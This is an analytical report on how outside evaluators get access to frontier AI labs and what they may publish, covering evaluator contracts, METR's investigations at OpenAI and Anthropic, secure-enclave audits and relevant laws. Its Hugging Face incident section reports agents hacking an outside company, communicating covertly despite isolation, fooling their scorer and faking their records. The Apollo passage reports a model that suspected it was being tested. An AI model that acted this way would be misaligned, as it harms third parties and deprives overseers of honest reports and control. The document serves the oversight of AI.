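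Longpre and colleagues also suggested letting several outside organisations choose the researchers. Each organisation, such as a university or nonprofit, would get its own API key from the company, share the key with people it trusted and be responsible for any misuse. This would spare the company from vetting thousands of strangers and stop it from rejecting its critics. The company would still have to agree to this. Under OpenAI's November 2026 policies, anyone running a service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval first.

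## What may invited evaluators see, and what may they publish?

Developers give a few invited evaluators much more access than their research programmes offer. An invited evaluator may test a model before its release, read its raw reasoning or use a version that never refuses. In exchange, the evaluator usually accepts limits on what it can publish. The evaluator may reach a wrong conclusion if the company withholds evidence, and readers have to take even a correct conclusion on trust if the company forbids publication of the evidence. Readers can allow for either restriction only if the evaluator is free to tell them about it.

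### OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who test its models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

One set of clauses calls the evaluator a "Supplier". It allows non-commercial research and academic publication if the Supplier discloses no confidential information without advance written permission and gets OpenAI's written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure".

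Confidential information includes almost everything an evaluator would want to write about. It covers what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and "Non-Public Models" and their outputs. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date, and each version counts separately. If an evaluator finds in June that an early version lies in 8% of conversations, and OpenAI releases only an improved version in August, the 8% figure is still confidential because the public never got the June version. The same applies to results from a helpful-only model that OpenAI never releases.

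Another excerpt is more generous. It seems to come from a different agreement, because it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party".

| What the evaluator wants to publish | "Supplier" excerpts | "Researcher" excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Results from a released model | Needs written approval | Not confidential in non-commercial research |
| Results from an unreleased version | Confidential; needs written permission | Confidential for two years, or longer if a trade secret, unless OpenAI approves publication |
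| The terms of the contract | Confidential | Not mentioned |
| Facts that are already public | Not confidential | Not confidential |

The "Supplier" excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but under this wording it could also block a report because the results were embarrassing. It lists several reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. The list can't show how many other reports OpenAI rejected, or how much evaluators softened a draft to get it approved.

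An evaluator who signed these clauses would also need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a veto. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts itself. But it calls them "illustrative" and doesn't say who signed which version, so readers of a particular evaluation still can't tell which terms applied.

### What OpenAI shows its evaluators

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release. It gives some evaluators more access when the question they are studying requires it. For GPT-5, groups testing biological and hacking risks had versions with and without safeguards, and several other groups could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also shared early versions of the model and some of its own test results.

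OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to check its methods rather than repeat an experiment themselves. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups could afford to do the same, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results. It later published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

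According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo and METR have had access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. This access mattered in a test where Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these runs and none of the comparison runs, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, so it may have behaved well because it thought it was being checked.

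Apollo needed the traces to discover this and permission to publish it. If OpenAI had shown Apollo the traces but kept the 52% figure out of the report, readers would have seen only the reassuring part of the result.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior.

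METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how that program worked.

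Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model would probably care more about these subjects than about the exact order of events in July.

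OpenAI also set the dates. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later.

#### What the investigators could see

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

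The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI, because they couldn't search its systems directly. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this selection left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

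To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Even a small random sample is likely to reveal large gaps. If a tenth of the activity had come from missing agents, the chance of tracing all 100 messages would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Other evaluators can use the same method to test whether a company has given them a representative selection, but they need a complete record to sample from. In this case, OpenAI supplied that record too.

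Problems unrelated to secrecy also limited the review. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, though about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the model often accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. Agents had also faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small, obvious cases.

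#### What they could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. This is much better for readers than a contract whose terms are confidential. METR could explain, for example, that its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning and that OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others, marked the paraphrases, and noted where OpenAI had removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

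OpenAI also influenced the report less formally, through comments on the draft that led METR to change some of its structure, emphasis and tone. METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Even so, readers can't tell whether the investigators softened a criticism, because such a change isn't visible in the way a blacked-out sentence is.

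OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It drew on the investigators' work, but they didn't see the account beforehand or check its claims. According to Fortune, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that it didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. The investigators' agreement didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so readers can't learn from their report whether OpenAI would notice another breach sooner.

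### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could bring more dangerous models sooner than anyone had planned for. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describe the arrangement. The table compares it with the investigation at OpenAI.

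| | Hugging Face investigation | Research acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days on site | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About 15 staff |
| Main evidence | Agents' transcripts and messages | Internal test scores, training compute, staff numbers, AI use and staff surveys |
| Main gaps in access | No queries to the main model; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |
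| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in API credits | None, but free tokens |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would be roughly 7 of the 9 extra points in this example.

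The result also depends on the method of calculation. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

#### Most of the best evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

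This reason could be about safety as well as business. If one company has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the method could speed up every developer, including careless ones. It would also end Anthropic's lead. As with hidden reasoning traces, the secrecy serves both purposes, and readers can't judge which explains more of it without seeing the removed text.

Anthropic did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. From these disclosures, readers know to put less weight on the published evidence than they otherwise might. Suppose an evaluator bases a conclusion on ten pieces of evidence and the company removes six. A reader who sees only the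 other four might think the conclusion was poorly supported, or might find them convincing without knowing that the missing six pointed the other way.

Readers can still check some of the work by seeing how the estimate changes with different methods and by looking for a similar acceleration in the public test scores of released Claude models. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check, because public scores show how fast the models improved but not why. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, so seeing it would have been more useful to them than if it had pointed clearly one way.

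#### Two versions of a risk report

Deep access can help the public even when most of the evidence stays secret. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August 2026 risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private report with the public one. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

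The public sentence wasn't false, but it understated the uncertainty. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this without the private report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

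### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This would let them check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to let evaluators in.

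*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements. The promises did need more detail, because an employee who works on billing sees far less than one who trains models, and most employees can't publish what they know. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the main model, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. By that standard, the investigators already had employee-like access to it. Evaluators need the same access as the employees responsible for the question under review, and they also need the right to publish, which those employees don't have.

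By 15 October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wrote that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also listed two other evaluators, SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR's study of research acceleration was more than two-thirds complete by then, so that study's limits don't show how the new arrangement will work in the long run.

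In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme for outside researchers. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A pilot can reasonably begin with less access than the finished programme, since both sides have to work out how to handle confidential material. But until OpenAI expands it, the pilot is a poor basis for the assurance that Altman's promise implied.

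### The dispute over publication

Both companies also made promises about editing. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in negotiations with them.

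*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the account as saying that both companies wanted strict control during the talks until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work.

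OpenAI replied that it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large. That would be a real improvement on the "Supplier" excerpts from 2025, which require written approval before any publication. A company that can only redact can weaken a report but can't block it. The improvement is smaller if the company can redact so much that the evaluator decides the rest isn't worth publishing.

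Companies have accepted looser publication terms for some work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers' internal use of AI, and the companies that took part had no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement. Reuters also saw a contract that says labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If both companies adopted such a clause, evaluators would have much stronger publication rights than METR had at Anthropic.

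METR's experience at Anthropic shows how a company could keep Amodei's promise while readers learn little. METR says it could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic controlled the evidence for them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that evaluators should work like scientists and publish as much evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra writes that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. With the evidence published, readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgement on difficult questions.

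Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods well enough to copy them, scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate, and outsiders could tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. The first reason conflicts most directly with Anthropic's case for redaction, because details that help a rival copy a safety method might also help it build a stronger model. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The third reason is harder for companies to answer, because outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator missed something if it publishes only a verdict.

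Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Even the Hugging Face report, which aimed to be as open as possible, left out the investigators' prompts and code. A company and an evaluator could sometimes agree to present the same evidence in a less revealing form. For example, an evaluator might report that a safety monitor missed 12 of 200 staged attacks without describing the attacks. This works better for test results than for a claim that a particular research method has doubled the pace of progress, because the evidence for that claim may be the method itself.

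### Leaks, customers and security

According to Reuters, the companies worry most that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could be useful to a competitor without copying any files. Companies face a similar risk when employees change jobs, and they manage it with contracts and by limiting who sees what. But evaluators may visit several competitors in the same year.

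One measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but it would be much more restrictive for whole organisations, since few have the necessary skills. METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August, and two of its staff made their final visit to OpenAI on 15 and 16 August. If the rule had covered the whole organisation, METR would have had to turn down or delay one of the two projects.

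Companies have also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators work. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen. But if the observer also attended interviews, an employee might be less willing to admit that a team had skipped a safety test. A company could reduce this problem by monitoring the evaluators' computers but keeping interviews private.

In February, METR (2026) described its six levels of confidentiality, which are meant to address the fear of leaks. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These rules limit how many people could leak a secret, but the model's developer still has to trust those who know it.

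Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents support keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI's on-site investigation allowed, but they do little to justify denying evaluators access to it there.

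Customer privacy is a separate concern because an evaluator who searches usage logs might read someone's medical questions or a firm's unreleased accounts without those customers' consent. Companies can remove names, or let the evaluator run searches that return only totals. Outside firms may also need protection in a published report. The Hugging Face investigators omitted some search terms because those terms named services that nobody had publicly linked to the attack. Neither concern justifies removing facts about a company's own models or decisions.

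### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. In September it chose Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty. According to a headline linked in Stan's article, Anthropic said in the same announcement that this isn't how it should work. Accenture also formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A harsh report could therefore put that partnership at risk as well as the evaluation fee, though Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic.

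OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or API credits, though some decline. No payment depends on the result, which prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract. METR refuses cash but accepts credits for its experiments. The $400,000 in OpenAI credits was useful only for studying the incident, so it gave METR much less reason to please the company than a fee of the same size would have.

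Non-profit evaluators face other doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Gyges objects to METR's ties to AI companies. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to these companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic, and that it has too few staff for the job anyway.

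Anthropic sensibly uses both a commercial firm and a non-profit, since they have different weaknesses and one might notice what the other misses, but it chose them both. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that an invited evaluator can contradict its host in public. If Anthropic responded to a harsher report by ending the arrangement, METR could tell the public that it had lost access, but it couldn't make Anthropic restore it.

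## How could outsiders get more access without everything being published?

METR could study how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access. Researchers without an invitation have little more than a customer account, and no company is likely to publish its best model's weights for them. Short of that, a company can offer researchers a better API, let auditors test the weights without copying them, publish evidence after a delay, or keep old models running. Governments can also require access, although their laws mostly give it to officials and appointed auditors.

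### An API for researchers

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what researchers would need from an API built for them. They examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers.

Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those used only models from inside the company. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment (getting models to do what people want) or the 25 on interpretability relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards company research because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations, then added others that cited those papers. It also can't include projects that researchers abandoned. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access could determine whether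 a project went ahead.

Missing information also leads to mistakes. One researcher explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, then learned after publication that this was wrong. Others couldn't tell whether two models they wanted to compare had started from the same base model.

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five groups:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts, seeing word probabilities and controlling how the model picks its words.
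- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further, on examples or with rewards.
- **Inspecting:** reading the weights, the activations, or the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect a result.
- **Modifying:** changing the internals while the model runs, for example by switching off one part to see what happens.
- **Background material:** training data, versions saved during training, related models and facts about the design.

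Researchers can modify a model without seeing the numbers inside it. For example, they can switch off part of the model and observe how its answers change. A company could therefore allow such experiments while keeping those numbers private.

The table lists the five features that Bucknall and Trager recommend, and what the main closed models offered in late 2026.

| Recommended feature | Why researchers want it | What exists now |
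|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | To explain a result | Version names and test results, but not the model's size or training data |
| Word probabilities and control over sampling | To measure rare answers and the full range of behaviour | Some APIs return the likeliest words' probabilities; Anthropic's newest API version has dropped the temperature setting |
| Stable versions | To repeat experiments | Dated snapshots, which companies may retire after little more than a year |
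| Fine-tuning | To find hidden abilities and study how training changes behaviour | OpenAI will stop accepting new training in January 2027; Anthropic's safety research programme excludes it |
| Model families | To compare models that differ in one respect | Several sizes, but no account of how their training differs |

Researchers have less control over some models than they did in 2023. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers adjust how a model chose its words, according to Bucknall and Trager.

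They left inspection and modification out of their recommendations because the internals are sensitive and the research methods were immature. That choice seems dated now that auditors have working tools for reading activations. But a research API might not need to expose much. In Goyal and colleagues' lie detection experiment, almost all the benefit of internal access came from a single layer.

Bucknall and Trager would give each project only the access it needs and reserve the most sensitive material for the most trusted researchers. A board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets what access, which would be fairer than leaving the choice to staff whose work a study might criticise. But trusted researchers, like invited evaluators, might be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions.

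### Testing weights without taking a copy

An auditor can examine a model's weights without the weights leaving the company, most simply by working in its offices and on its computers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a separate team reads confidential files but stays out of decisions that could exploit them. The company can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens.

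Testing at the company's site protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's, because a company that can watch the tests can train its next model on the questions. Bucknall and Trager describe a partial solution from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The company gives the auditor a mock model, the auditor writes test code for it, and the company then runs that code on the real model. The auditor never gets direct access to the real model, but the company could still read the questions.

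A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. Suppose a biosecurity group has 1,000 secret questions about dangerous viruses and wants to know how many a closed model can answer. The test could run like this:

1. The company supplies a mock model, and the group writes and debugs its test program on it.
2. Both sides read the program, which doesn't contain the questions, and agree that it will output only a total score.
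3. They load the program into the enclave. The chip signs a report with the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Each side checks that it matches the program they agreed on.
4. The company sends the encrypted weights and the group sends its encrypted questions and answer key. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the program marks them.
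6. Both sides learn that the model got 640 right, and the enclave deletes everything else.

Enclave testing lets a group question a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it using OpenMined's software on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The trial is evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't show that a company could run its largest model this way, spread over many machines and connected to search and other tools. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently.

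The chip's report identifies the program but doesn't prove that the company supplied the model its customers use. The enclave could compute a hash of the weights, which the auditor could compare with one the company published at release. The auditor would still have to check the public product through an ordinary account.

#### What can still leak

A total score reveals very little about a model. A number between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits of information, so 10,000 scores carry about 12 kilobytes, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nobody could steal the weights through the scores, but someone could write a program that uses them to leak a password or a fact about the design, so both sides have to read the code.

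More detailed outputs carry a greater risk of revealing the model's weights or design. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 4,096 entries, an auditor who records *x* and *y* for 4,096 suitably different inputs can solve for the whole matrix. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues say that even word probabilities can reveal details such as a model's internal width. The company can reduce these risks by rounding the numbers, limiting queries, or letting the auditor's code use activations inside the enclave without exporting them.

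The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from enclaves and could forge the reports meant to prove what software is running. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a company has in its own data centre. An auditor who distrusts the company would therefore want the test to run on a neutral party's hardware.

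A company could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. It publishes a hash of its weights and later proves that the same weights produced a certain result, without revealing them. Outsiders don't have to trust a chip, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method isn't feasible for most tests of a large model today.

Enclaves suit a fixed test with secret questions but are worse for open-ended investigation, where an auditor reads a strange answer and decides what to try next. The auditor can't do this if the enclave releases only a score. The company could let the auditor read the transcripts, but it would then have to trust the auditor with them, as it would on site.

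### What an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates below are very rough.

| Level | What the auditor should catch | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
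| AAL-2 | Careless work; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

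The level determines what an auditor can honestly conclude. At AAL-1, the auditor might write that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

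At the upper levels, auditors assume that the company may be lying. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. At AAL-4, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control here and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an AI safety agreement.

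Two of their other ideas would help at any level. A certificate should lapse when the company makes an important change to the system. And if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

A single grade can hide how uneven an audit was. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, but it covered only one question and didn't assess the company's safeguards as a whole, so calling it an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic would be misleading. Cost also limits who can do this work. The cheapest audit costs $300,000, which is 300 times the $1,000 grants that companies give to outside researchers.

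### Publishing later

A secret that would help attackers or rivals today may be harmless in two years. Security researchers already delay publication, typically giving a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar rule for outside evaluators who test a released model. A company that has signed the Code can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would materially increase a serious risk.

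A company could apply the same idea to its own evidence. For example, Anthropic could seal the full version of METR's report, including the material it removed, publish the hash immediately, and promise to release the text after 18 months. Readers could then recompute the hash to check that nobody had edited the text. The two-year limit in OpenAI's contract for "Researchers" already works in a similar way.

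Such promises are easier to make because the field moves quickly. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months, so a measurement of what a model could do soon stops being sensitive. But a research method may stay valuable for longer, and instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous.

The main drawback of delayed disclosure is that the evidence arrives too late to affect the decision it concerns. If Anthropic had misjudged a model's risks in August 2026, readers would find out in 2028. The disclosure would still let scientists check how reliable past evaluations were and give evaluators a reason to be careful. It works best if the material comes out automatically and the company has to convince someone else to grant an extension.

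### Access to retired models

Keeping retired models online is expensive, but a company could run them for only part of the year. Suppose an old model needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Keeping it online permanently costs about $210,000 a year, while opening it to researchers for one week every three months costs about $16,000, plus staff time. Researchers could submit their experiments in advance and run them together.

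A company could also deposit a model's encrypted weights with a university computing centre or a national library. This would preserve the weights if the company closed or lost interest, but it would give thieves another target. Theft matters less for a model much weaker than those anyone can download. The company might then publish the weights, as xAI did with Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025.

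The archive should also include the serving software, system prompts and filters, and a few thousand answers recorded while the product was live. Later users could use those answers to test whether the revived model behaves like the original.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers don't need the company's permission to study an open-weight model and assume that closed ones work similarly. In 2023 this often failed because the open models weren't good enough. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of variables, as when a user says that *x* stands for a certain word. GPT-4 could do this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so there was little point in looking inside it for the mechanism. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned that abilities found only in the largest models were difficult to study.

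That objection is weaker now that the best open-weight models are only months behind. But models with similar scores may behave differently. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built jailbreak prompts on open-weight models and tried them on closed ones. The prompts worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. A researcher who had tested only PaLM 2 would have badly overestimated how vulnerable Claude 2 was.

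"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that its prompts, developed on open models, worked well on OpenAI's models partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's reasoning, Qwen may be an unusually good stand-in for Claude, though this is a guess that still needs testing.

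Findings from open models carry over to closed ones better when they concern behaviour than when they concern internal mechanisms. If several unrelated open models share a behaviour, a closed model trained by similar methods probably has it too, and researchers can often check this through the API. For example, a team might find that open models flatter users who claim to be experts, and trace this to a particular pattern of activations. The team could then test whether Claude does the same, but not whether the same pattern causes it. Researchers also can't learn from an open model how well a closed product's private filters work.

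### Who has a legal right to look?

The arrangements so far depend on a company's willingness to grant access or on open models. The table compares the main laws and proposals that could give outsiders more access.

| Measure | Who can get access | To what | What may stay secret | What it offers independent scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | Trade secrets and other confidential information | Access only if the Commission appoints them |
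| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Qualified outside evaluators whom the company accepts | The released model, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards | Sensitive business information and details that would weaken safeguards | Possible access, and protection against retaliation |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody gets access to models; state officials receive safety reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Published safety documents |
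| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody gets access to models; state officials receive safety reports | Mainly incident reports | Much the same as in California | Published safety documents |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): yearly audit | An auditor hired by the developer | Records, staff and systems needed for the audit | As in California, plus methods of preventing risk | A redacted report |
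| FRONTIER Act (proposed): verification | A government-licensed verifier hired by the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Much the same as for the yearly audit, plus personal information | A redacted report |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Periodic evaluation of the company and its models | Depends on the final wording | No general right of access |
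| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | The company can ask for changes that protect trade secrets or security | A right to apply through the regulator |

#### Europe

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 92 to evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it is obeying the law, or if the model may pose a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest power in the table, but a university group can't use it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a serious risk, which may prompt an evaluation.

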